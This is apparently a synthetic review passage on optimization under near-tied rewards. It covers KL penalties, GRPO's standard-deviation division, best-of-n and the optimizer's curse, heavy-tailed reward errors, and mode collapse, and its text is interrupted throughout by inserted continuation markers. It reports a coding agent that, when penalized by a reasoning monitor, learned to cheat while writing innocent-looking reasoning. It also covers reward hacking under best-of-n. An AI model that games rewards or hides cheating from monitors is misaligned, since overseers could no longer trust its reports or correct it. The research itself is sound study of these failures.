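A tiny reward difference can change behavior a lot when the KL penalty for changing is even smaller. If the reference model answers "red" and "green" equally often, switching entirely to "red" raises the average proxy reward by only 0.005 and adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty for switching is 0.069, far more than the gain, so the policy hardly moves. At β = 0.001, the penalty is only 0.0007, so the policy gives up almost all of its variety for a gain of about 0.005.

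Only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters, so a developer who changes reward models without adjusting β can accidentally change the strength of the optimization.

### Evidence from training runs

Xu tested how sensitive real training is to small changes, using a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Separate reward models scored its answers to safety, human-values and general prompts. In one comparison, two training runs differed only by a slight change to the safety reward model. In another, the reward models stayed the same, but one run left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that both changes led to large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

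The training settings favored this outcome. The KL coefficient was 0.001, and training normalized rewards within groups of eight answers, which can magnify small gaps. The 200 ambiguous prompts may also have had a larger effect than their number suggests, since they lay on the boundary that the safety benchmarks test. But Xu calls the change to the reward model slight without measuring how far it moved the scores, so the experiment can't show how much behavior changed per unit of reward. Xu also describes only one trained model per condition. Random sampling can make runs with identical rewards end differently, and separating that variation from the effect of the reward would take several runs per condition. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks a systematic empirical test.

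Other cases in the paper involve larger interventions. In one, OpenAI researchers penalized a coding agent when a monitor caught signs of cheating in its written reasoning. The agent solved more tasks honestly, but it also learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Xu interprets this as a jump between strategies but concedes that the size of the reward change is unknown. The case shows that patching a reward can produce a new unwanted strategy, but it is weak evidence about tiny differences because the penalty may have been large.

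### Policies that never reach the optimum

Xu's theorems describe exact optima, but real training stops early, which is a serious objection to applying them. If the starting point, samples and number of steps stay the same, each ordinary training step depends smoothly on the rewards, and so does the final policy.

With enough training, a small reward gap can shift a model's answers as far as a large one. Let p be the probability that a model choosing between "red" and "green" answers "red," and let g be how much higher "red" scores. Gradient ascent on the expected reward, with no penalty and no sampling noise, raises the log odds of "red" at a rate of g · p(1 − p). If we measure training as the learning rate times the number of steps, moving from 50% to 90% "red" takes 13.3/g units, or about 13 units for a gap of 1 and 1,330 for a gap of 0.01. After 100 units, "red" reaches 99% with the larger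 gap but only 56% with the smaller one.

Stopping early therefore protects against near-ties only if the reward alone moves the policy. Xu points out that sampling constantly adds noise to training, which can push a policy around when several strategies earn nearly the same reward. *RAGEN-2* calculates this effect. If every update is independent noise with mean zero and variance v, the expected squared distance from the starting point after T steps at learning rate η is η²Tv, so it keeps growing even though the updates favor no direction. If two answers have exactly equal rewards, this drift can still carry the policy toward one of them.

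### What GRPO's division does to small gaps

GRPO can remove the protection that slow learning gives against tiny reward differences, because its advantages don't depend on the scale of the rewards. Four answers with rewards of 0.700, 0.701, 0.702 and 0.703 have a mean of 0.7015 and a standard deviation of about 0.0011. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same advantages.

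Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* uses 10⁻⁴, which lowers the largest advantage in the first group from 1.34 to 1.23. If the rewards were 0.70000, 0.70001, 0.70002 and 0.70003, the same constant would lower it to 0.13. The constant therefore suppresses only differences much smaller than those in most near-ties.

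*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* proves that for 0/1 rewards, GRPO's update on a prompt equals the group's standard deviation times a direction that points from the wrong answers toward the right ones. With k correct answers out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards removes their scale, so the update is the same for rewards of 0.70 and 0.71. In the two-answer model with large groups, the log odds of "red" therefore rise at a rate of √(p(1 − p)), which does not depend on g. The table compares the training needed to go from 50% to 90% "red."

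| Gap between the two rewards | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 5.3 |
| 0.1 | 133 | 5.3 |
| 0.01 | 1,330 | 5.3 |

With the division, a near-tie changes the policy as quickly as a clear difference in quality.

The effect is mild when a program checks the answers. In a group of eight with 0/1 rewards, the standard deviation is 0.33 if one answer is correct and 0.5 if four are. Dividing by it can therefore change the relative weight of two prompts by a factor of at most 1.51, as *Many Right Answers* also calculates. If all eight answers are right or all are wrong, the rewards tie and the prompt has no effect on the policy, apart from any KL penalty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured success rates, this would happen in 44% of groups of eight. If a learned reward model replaced the checker, small differences in its scores could produce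 full-sized updates from those groups.

### When the division hurts and when it helps

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains the harm with a simple model in which each reward is a true value plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards gives every prompt about the same influence, whether the rewards differ because of quality or noise. For example, if the true values of the answers have a standard deviation of 1 for one prompt and 0.01 for another, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for both, the second prompt's rewards vary about a tenth as much as the first's. Without the division, the second prompt has about a tenth of the influence. With it, the two prompts have about equal influence, although noise accounts for 99% of the variance in the second prompt's rewards.

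Within a single prompt, the division scales signal and noise by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The harm comes from giving near-ties more weight relative to prompts the policy could learn from.

To test the effect, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 real chatbot prompts with a learned reward model and eight responses per prompt. They ran GRPO and two variants of it, each with and without the division. The variants also reward responses for differing from the rest of their group. One measures difference by shared four-word sequences, and the other, called Darling, uses a classifier that judges whether two responses mean the same thing. GPT-4o judged response quality, and the researchers measured diversity by counting the distinct meanings among repeated answers to the same prompt.

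| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate, with → without the division | Creative writing win rate | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7 → 52.6 | 61.1 → 68.1 | 2.08 → 2.28 |
| Quality and wording | 48.5 → 53.8 | 65.3 → 71.9 | 2.79 → 3.59 |
| Quality and meaning (Darling) | 51.6 → 55.2 | 69.7 → 68.8 | 3.35 → 5.49 |

Dropping the division improved eight of the nine results. The exception, creative writing under Darling, fell by less than the measurement uncertainty. The gain in diversity was small when the reward measured only quality. The original model gave 5.28 distinct answers, so the division accounts for little of the variety that ordinary GRPO removed.

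These results fit the noise explanation but don't rule out others. Removing the division also changes the size of the reward term relative to the KL penalty, so a different β might have produced some of the same gains. The researchers did not measure how much of the reward variation on each prompt was noise. But the division made little difference on math problems with 0/1 rewards, as the noise explanation predicts for rewards without noise.

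Written out for K sampled answers, the lower bound from *RAGEN-2* on the mean squared error of GRPO's update is

(1/K) · (σ²/RV) · S,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the rewards, RV is the total variance of the rewards for that prompt, and S measures how strongly the policy's parameters respond to a typical answer. The formula seems to allow unlimited error as RV approaches zero, but RV includes the noise, so σ²/RV can't exceed 1. In a near-tie it is close to 1. The danger is therefore an update of normal size that consists mostly of noise, rather than an enormous one.

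The researchers trained language models on puzzles, navigation, math and other tasks. In one experiment, they sorted the prompts for Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, by reward variance at each step and trained four models, each on a different quarter. Models trained on the two highest-variance quarters solved 21.1% and 19.5% of the test puzzles, while the other two solved 10.7% and 11.0%. The models learned much less from prompts on which every attempt earned almost the same reward.

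Filtering out low-variance prompts also raised average success across four tasks, by 3.7 percentage points under GRPO and 0.8 under Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by each prompt's standard deviation. We would expect this gap if the division amplifies noise. But filtering helped PPO most, by 6.9 points, and PPO doesn't divide by a separate standard deviation for each prompt either. *RAGEN-2* offers a broader explanation that applies with or without this division. When rewards barely differ, the KL penalty and the entropy bonus make up most of the update, and they push every answer in the same way whatever the prompt.

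Reward variance is also an imperfect sign of useful information, because noise increases it too. The researchers made moves in FrozenLake, a navigation game, increasingly random. Filtering kept a clear advantage up to 50% randomness, but the advantage mostly disappeared at 80%. A reward model that makes large errors on some prompts could cause the same problem, because a filter would favor those prompts. These experiments used rewards from games and programmed checks, so they provide only indirect evidence about scores from learned reward models.

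In the same experiments, GRPO averaged 67.5% success before filtering, compared with 55.8% for Dr. GRPO. Almost all of the difference came from FrozenLake, where GRPO reached 70.9% and Dr. GRPO 23.2%. On the other three tasks they were within a percentage point of each other. FrozenLake gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so successes can be rare, and Lambert defends the division in such cases. The comparison isn't a clean test of the division, because Dr. GRPO also treats answer length differently.

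Two other results favor the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO* simulates training on 6,000 prompts with 0/1 rewards and finds that GRPO makes progress on the hardest ones while Dr. GRPO stalls. In *Many Right Answers*, dividing within each group improved a 2-billion-parameter model under both fractional and 0/1 rewards once the researchers controlled the length of its lists. Without that control, a 3-billion-parameter recommender trained on fractional rewards went badly wrong, and its KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps.

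### Random and fixed rules for ties

When scores tie exactly, the optimizer needs a rule for choosing. A fixed rule always makes the same choice. For example, NumPy, a widely used software library, returns the first of several equal maxima, so the order of a list can determine what every user sees. A random rule spreads the choices out but makes behavior harder to reproduce. If the reward is a single number, both rules give the same expected reward.

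When an agent tracks several objectives, how it breaks ties can change which route it prefers. Suppose it earns separate points for speed and safety, and its user cares only about the lower of the two. At the end of one route, the agent can choose 10 for speed and 2 for safety, or 2 for speed and 10 for safety. The options tie because each is worth 2 to the user. An agent that flips a coin learns averages of 6 and 6, so it values the route at 6. It then rejects another route that reliably earns 4 and 4, even though every trip on the first route is worth only 2. An agent that always chooses the first option learns 10 and 2, correctly values the route at 2, and takes the better route.

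Vamplew and colleagues (2024) found that avoiding random tie-breaking reduced the errors but did not eliminate them (*Value Function Interference and Greedy Action Selection in Value-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*). Even if the agent always makes the same choice, chance in the environment can mix very different outcomes into a misleading average.

Neither rule affects near-ties, such as scores of 0.71 and 0.70, because the scores are not equal. An optimizer could instead treat all answers scoring within δ of the top score as tied and choose among them at random. By the argument behind the 2ε bound, this loses at most 2ε + δ of true value per choice. With two answers, the probability of choosing the higher-scoring one still jumps from 50% to 100% when the gap between their scores exceeds δ.

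## What does best-of-n sampling select when candidates are nearly equal?

Best-of-n sampling returns the top-scoring candidate, however small its lead. That candidate's score is usually too high, because a candidate is more likely to come first if the error in its score is positive.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three options are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each option's value with an independent Gaussian error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then picks the option with the highest estimate. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options, the highest averages 1.54. The expected disappointment is the average amount by which the chosen option's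 estimate exceeds its true value.

The curse doesn't require Gaussian errors or equal options. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and b the option that is really best. Option b is worth at least as much as i, and i's estimate is at least as high as b's, so

estimate(i) − value(i) ≥ estimate(i) − value(b) ≥ estimate(b) − value(b).

If the estimates are unbiased, the last difference averages zero. The first must then average zero or more.

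When all three options are worth zero, the analyst loses nothing by picking any of them, and the disappointment comes only from a wrong forecast. The choice can cause a loss only when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler also tried three options worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, with the same errors as before. The disappointment figures in their original paper came from a faulty simulation, so the table gives some of the corrected results from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

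| Spacing Δ | Chance of choosing the best option | Expected disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

When the options are spaced 0.2 apart, the analyst picks the best one 42% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. The chosen option's estimated value averages about 0.87, but its actual value averages about 0.03, out of a possible 0.2.

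Errors do less harm when the options share them. Suppose two options have equal value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the analyst picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors always match, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time, so it is right on average.

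### How much of the gain is real

The candidates in best-of-n sampling are random outputs of a model, so their true values vary as well as their errors. Suppose both are Gaussian and independent, with standard deviation σ_V for the true values and σ_X for the errors. The proxy reward is their sum, and its standard deviation is S = √(σ_V² + σ_X²). Let m_n be the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for n = 4 and 2.51 for n = 100. The winner's proxy reward then exceeds that of an average candidate by

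proxy gain = m_n · S.

To find how much of this is real, we need the expected true value of a candidate with a known score. For independent Gaussians, a candidate that scores u above average has an expected true value σ_V²/S² · u above average. Gao and colleagues interpret this identity to mean that the optimizer selects partly for true value and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. The identity also holds for the winner, because the other candidates' scores reveal nothing more about its true value once its own score is known. Multiplying the proxy gain by σ_V²/S² gives

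true gain = m_n · σ_V² / S.

In a near-tie with σ_V = 0.1 and σ_X = 0.5, S is about 0.51. With 100 candidates, the proxy gain is about 1.28, of which about 0.05 is true gain and 1.23 is error. The table compares this case with one in which the candidates really differ.

| n | Proxy gain, σ_V = 0.1 | True gain, σ_V = 0.1 | Proxy gain, σ_V = 1 | True gain, σ_V = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 0.92 |
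| 16 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 1.28 | 0.05 | 2.80 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 1.65 | 0.06 | 3.62 | 2.90 |

The share of the gain that is real doesn't depend on n. It is 80% when the candidates differ clearly and 4% when they are nearly equal. A developer who watched only the proxy reward would see substantial progress in both cases.

Best-of-n still does slightly better than chance in the near-tie. The winner of 100 candidates has about a 64% chance of being better than a fresh sample from the model. But raising the true value by 0.1, one standard deviation, takes about three million candidates, compared with four if the scores were perfect.

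The rest of the gain in score comes from scoring errors, so if a trait such as length inflates the scores, the winners will tend to have that trait.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior belief about the option's value, then pick the option with the highest resulting expectation. This removes the expected disappointment if the prior and the assumed error distribution are right, though Ben-Haim asks where an analyst would get those distributions. In the Gaussian example, the remedy multiplies every score's distance from the average by 0.04. The winner's forecast falls from 1.28 to an accurate 0.05, but the same candidate still wins.

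Shrinking scores toward the mean to account for error changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true values have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Answer A scores 1.0 with an error of standard deviation 1, and answer B scores 0.6 with an error of standard deviation 0.2. Their expected true values are 0.20 and 0.52, so B is the better choice. An ordinary reward model can't support this correction because it doesn't estimate the error in each score.

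### Why the tails of the errors matter

In the Gaussian model, adding candidates never makes the expected result worse, but this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x as x grows. Extreme values are then uncommon but not negligible, as with large losses in financial markets.

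In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how such errors affect optimization. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. Two of their theorems concern outputs whose proxy reward, again the true value plus an independent error, exceeds a threshold. Best-of-n selects roughly these outputs when n is large.

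If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true values, the expected true value of the selected outputs falls back to that of an output drawn without selection as the score threshold rises, because a very high score then almost always comes from a very large error on an ordinary output. If the errors have a light enough tail, as Gaussian errors do, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit. In a near-tie, though, the true value often does have an upper limit. For example, when a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, no amount of sampling can find a better answer than "red."

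The other main theorems concern policies with a limited KL divergence from the reference model. If the reference model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above x is 1/x³. A policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. Its average reward would rise by about 1.5, at a KL divergence of 0.013. It could get the same increase from rewards above a million at a divergence of 0.00003. If the extreme rewards are errors, the true value hardly changes.

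With light-tailed rewards, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain in reward. If the error and the true value are also independent and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the true value without limit.

Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with n from 1 to 65,536, running 100 trials for each combination of distributions. The true values had a standard deviation of 2 and followed either a normal distribution or a mildly heavy-tailed Student t distribution. Most of the errors had a standard deviation of 1. The results varied with the shape of the errors:

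| Errors | True value of the selected output as n grew |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rose throughout |
| Student t or lognormal (six combinations) | Rose, then declined; in five of the six, the decline began at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 |
| Lévy, with infinite variance | Never rose clearly above the starting level |

These settings favored the optimizer, since the true values varied twice as much as the errors in all but the Lévy case. In a near-tie, the errors vary more than the true values, so heavy-tailed errors should dominate the selection at a smaller n.

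The researchers also produced the effect in reinforcement learning. They trained a one-billion-parameter language model on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. The training software adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target of 0.5. The proxy reward still passed one billion, and the model filled its answers with "the."

Real reward models seem to have lighter tails. Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models to score 30,000 random strings, and one of the two to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, but one for random strings was ambiguous. They also searched for strings that a reward model scored unusually highly. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would give a KL divergence of about 13, while raising the average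 reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer strings with far higher scores.

The theorems suggest that more optimization should keep helping if errors are light-tailed, but Gao and colleagues saw the true reward fall. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because errors and true values are not independent. In their example, true values follow a standard normal distribution. The errors have a variance of 4 for outputs with true values between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. The proxy reward is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. Yet nearly all the very high scores go to outputs in the middle range, so selecting for high scores can't raise the true value much above 1.

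Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic result in reinforcement learning, but bounding the scores helps best-of-n less. Squeezing the scores into a fixed range without changing their order doesn't affect which candidate is selected. Lowering all scores above a ceiling to that ceiling does change the result, but it creates exact ties among the top candidates. Best-of-n has a different safeguard, which is that it can't return any output more than n times as often as the reference model does. Quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, have the same kind of safeguard.

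### When worse answers have more variable scores

Errors can also be larger for one kind of answer than for another. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this case for problems where every answer is either correct or wrong. Best-of-n succeeds only if the highest-scoring correct answer outscores the highest-scoring wrong one. The result depends mostly on which group scores higher on average when there are few candidates, and on which group's scores extend further upward when there are many.

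The effect of a second candidate is easy to calculate. Let p be the chance that one sample is correct and q the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. With two candidates, best-of-n succeeds if both are correct, or if one is correct and wins. The probability of success is p² + 2p(1 − p)q, which exceeds p exactly when q is above one half. The long-run result depends on the tails instead, so the two can point in different directions. Yano and colleagues distinguish four phases:

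| A correct answer usually outscores a wrong one | Group with the stronger upper tail | Typical accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Correct | Rises |
| No | Correct | Falls, then rises |
| Yes | Wrong | Rises, then falls |
| No | Wrong | Falls |

They call the third phase reward hacking. If both groups have Gaussian scores, it occurs when correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w) but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation (σ_w > σ_c). The maximum of n Gaussian scores is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate point where wrong answers catch up:

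n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

n* falls quickly as the means get closer. If the standard deviations differ by 0.3, n* is about 268,000 when the means differ by 1.5, about 260 when they differ by 1, and 4 when they differ by 0.5. The approximation is poor at small n, but it suggests that when two groups have nearly equal average scores, the group with more variable scores starts to win after only a few samples.

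The same reasoning applies when one of two kinds of acceptable answer is slightly better. Suppose half the candidates are of the better kind, and a reward model gives them scores with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. It gives the others scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.3. The better kind wins 52% of direct comparisons, but best-of-100 returns it only 22% of the time. With a second reward model that has the same means but a standard deviation of 1 for both kinds, best-of-100 would return the better kind 56% of the time. A test of pairwise accuracy would barely distinguish the two reward models.

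Even when correct answers have the stronger tail, best-of-n improves much more slowly with an imperfect reward model than with a perfect selector. A selector that always recognized a correct answer would fail only when all n samples were wrong, and the probability of that, (1 − p)ⁿ, falls exponentially. With Gaussian scores and σ_c > σ_w, Yano and colleagues show that the probability of failure falls roughly as a power of n, with exponent 1 − (σ_c/σ_w)². If the standard deviation is 20% larger for correct answers, drawing ten times as many candidates reduces the probability of failure by a factor of about 2.8, ignoring slower-changing terms. If the standard deviations are equal and correct answers have the higher mean, the probability of failure falls more slowly than any power of n.

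To see which phase real reward models fall into, the researchers used 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from mathematics and programming benchmarks, and six reward models scored the answers. On average, correct answers had the higher mean score in all 18 reported combinations of reward model, answer-writing model and dataset, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. At the level of individual problems, 71% of cases met both conditions for reward hacking.

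However, accuracy didn't collapse in 71% of cases. For the four reward models with full results, average accuracy was higher at n = 8,192 than at n = 32; for one, it rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. The conditions describe what happens as n grows without limit, and the turning point can lie far beyond any practical number of samples. Skewed distributions also usually fit the scores better than a Gaussian did, and n* depends on the part of the distribution where that difference matters most.

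### Stopping before the scores mislead

Yano and colleagues use the formula for n* to decide when to stop sampling, without needing correctness labels. After each new score, a program fits two overlapping Gaussian distributions to all the scores so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of correct answers. It stops sampling if the other distribution has the larger standard deviation and the estimated n* is no greater than the number of candidates already drawn. The program then returns the candidate with the highest score. It never stops before 32 candidates, because the approximation is unreliable for smaller samples.

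With a budget of 8,192 samples, the rule saved 21–28% of the compute for three of the reward models and changed overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For a fourth, which Malik and colleagues trained, it saved 32% and raised accuracy from 34.3% to 35.0%.

On problems where reward hacking occurred, accuracy with the fourth reward model fell from 19.0% at n = 32 to 5.7% at n = 8,192. Early stopping raised the 5.7% to 11.6%, so it prevented less than half of the decline. Stopping every problem at 32 would have avoided the decline but reduced overall accuracy to 31.5%.

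The rule is least useful for near-ties. When two kinds of answer have almost the same scores, the program can't reliably separate them or tell which is better. The wrong answers had the higher mean in 11% of the cases examined. Most of these cases were harmless, but in 1.4% of cases the correct answers also had the larger variance, so stopping could prevent a later recovery. The researchers suggest stopping only if the two means differ by at least 1, which would reduce the harmful cases to 0.4% but would also mean that the rule never applies to near-ties.

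### How much optimization the data can support

The first systematic measurements of this rise and fall came from Gao and colleagues in 2022. They described the true reward under best-of-n with a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, then

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the reference model, and α and β are constants fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction up to n = 60,000. The decline can be very gradual in terms of n. If the peak came at 100 candidates, the formula would put the return to zero at about five million.

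Gao and colleagues attribute the two parts of the curve mainly to different kinds of error. Independent noise lowers α, while they think β comes mostly from reward models that fail on unusual outputs. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

More training data improved the results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance, but beyond that they improved steadily as data increased. The researchers found no simple formula for the effect of data on α and β. Their labels contained no random errors, because the answer with the higher true reward always counted as preferred, however small the difference.

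Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) take up the question of data in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. In their theoretical model, possible responses have independent Gaussian true values with standard deviation σ, and any given prompt makes a fraction p of them relevant. The dataset contains M comparisons. They prove that a policy with a KL divergence of at most K from a reference model that knows nothing about the rewards can gain no more than

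σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is that the policy can't become very selective while staying close to the reference model. The second comes from the data, because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are relevant to a given prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so the expected value of such a response is the average. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't do better than picking the best of about 2pM random draws, and the expected value of the best draw grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws.

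Aouad and colleagues also construct datasets and policies whose gains grow at the same rate, so the limit can't be much lower. They conclude that K should grow with log(pM). Under best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1 for large n, so ten times as much data would justify about ten times as many candidates. The gain from doing both is modest, because √(log M) rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain is also proportional to σ, so it is small when the responses are nearly equal.

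They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge, which compared 300 pairs of answers for each of 1,000 prompts. They then trained smaller reward models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average true reward that best-of-n reached at any n.

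For the smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) fit this peak with r² = 0.992. A curve based on log M fit almost as well (r² = 0.990), while one based on M itself fit much worse (r² = 0.571). Returns therefore diminish strongly as M grows, but the two logarithmic fits are too close to tell which formula is right for this model. For the two larger reward models, the square-root version fit significantly better when the labels had no noise.

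### Random label noise and systematic error

Aouad and colleagues then repeated the experiment with noisy labels. They drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probability and kept it fixed throughout training, rather than always preferring the answer with the higher true reward. This reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The reversals fell mainly on close pairs, where the formula makes them most likely, so the noise resembled the uncertain choices people make in near-ties.

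With noisy labels, the peak reward still rose with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, although the fit was somewhat looser. r² fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest reward model and from 0.989 to 0.963 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Because r² measures how closely the curve fit the results, these figures don't show how much the noise reduced the reward. The paper reports no noisy-label fit for the largest reward model.

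Their theory predicts the same rate of growth with noisy labels, but with a smaller constant when the noise is large relative to σ. For example, suppose a policy draws two responses and returns the one with the better label. With perfect labels, it gains 0.56σ on average. With Bradley-Terry labels, it keeps about 64% of that gain if σ = 1, but only 9% if the responses are nearly tied, with σ = 0.1. Learning real but small differences therefore takes many more comparisons.

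Random labeling mistakes cancel out as data accumulate, but systematic errors, such as labelers' shared preference for a format that doesn't make answers better, remain. Two reward models trained on separate sets of labels would make different random mistakes but both learn the shared preference. The experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues leave out systematic labeling errors because both treat a large reward model's scores as the true reward. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that human labelers can choose answers that only appear to match what they want.

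More comparison data can make a systematic error more influential by reducing the random errors that obscure it. Suppose all the candidates are equally good, but half of them use a format that raises their score by 0.1. If random errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, best-of-100 selects a candidate in that format about 62% of the time. With a hundred times as many comparisons, the standard deviation might fall to 0.05 while the bias stays at 0.1, and best-of-100 would then select a candidate in that format more than 99% of the time.

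## Which of many equally good answers survives reinforcement learning?

Best-of-n sampling leaves the model unchanged, so another round of sampling can still produce a different answer. Reinforcement learning changes the model's probabilities. It can concentrate them on one or a few answers, which researchers call mode collapse, and make other equally good answers so rare that users never see them.

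### How models choose among equal options

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o to draw answers from distributions stated in the prompt. They made 200 separate calls per distribution at a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's own probabilities unchanged. Across seven distributions, GPT-4o gave the same answer in over 94% of calls. Several distributions were unequal, such as 70% A and 30% B, so always answering A at least picked the likelier option. In others, some options were equally likely. When told to choose evenly among the numbers 1 to 5, GPT-4o gave one number 94.3% of the time. When told to split its answers evenly between the first and last of five options, it almost always chose the first.

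The model also favored certain answers when the prompt asked for a random pick. It chose 42 in 78% of calls that asked for a number from 1 to 100, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When the prompt ruled out 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

Jang and colleagues looked for the source of this habit by comparing small open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They measured the share of a model's probability that would have to move to match the target distribution. For five equal options, this share is 0 if the model chooses evenly and 0.8 if it always gives the same answer. After tuning, it rose from 0.11 to 0.45 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.15 to 0.40 for Mistral 7B, and it reached 0.8 for Qwen2.5 7B.

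Reinforcement learning can't be the only cause, because Mistral's tuning reportedly used only example answers. OLMo-2's developers released a checkpoint from every stage of training. Its average distance over five targets was 0.236 before tuning, 0.321 after training on examples, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added only about 0.03, though it might have added more if the earlier stages had not already narrowed the model's choices.

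Newer models vary widely in how often they repeat the same answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 choices among equivalent options, with 50 draws each and no written reasoning. They scored the spread of answers from 0 (always the same) to 1 (perfectly even). On English text, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, while Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 Fast both scored 0.78. Kimi K2.5 scored only 0.18 in Chinese, so a model's tendency to repeat itself also depends heavily on the prompt.

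Most of the models scored above 0.87 when asked for a random four-digit PIN. By the paper's formula, 50 draws from 10,000 numbers can't score above 0.42, so these scores must be on another scale. They suggest the models seldom repeated a PIN, but can't show that every PIN was equally likely.

One test used four copies of a picture of a rose, one with a 1% blur that people don't normally notice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the blurred rose in 44 of 50 English trials and all 50 Chinese ones. The blur may have broken the tie, but the blurred rose was third in the row, and a preference for that position would produce the same result.

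### Collapse among correct solutions

For most users, whether a model trained to solve problems still finds different solutions matters more than whether it can flip coins. Training can make outputs less varied just by removing wrong answers. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes this from collapse, where variety among correct answers is lost, by measuring only how probability is divided among the correct answers. If their shares have entropy H, the effective number of solutions is exp(H).

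Suppose a policy gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a wrong one 0.5. The correct answers have 60% and 40% of their combined probability, so the effective number of correct answers is 1.96. If training eliminates the wrong answer and keeps those shares, the effective number stays at 1.96, and no collapse has occurred.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a benchmark of problems with several solutions, such as coloring a graph or planning a meal from a pantry. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem and measured the chance that two correct answers to the same problem differ. It fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test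 problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so for as few as 22.

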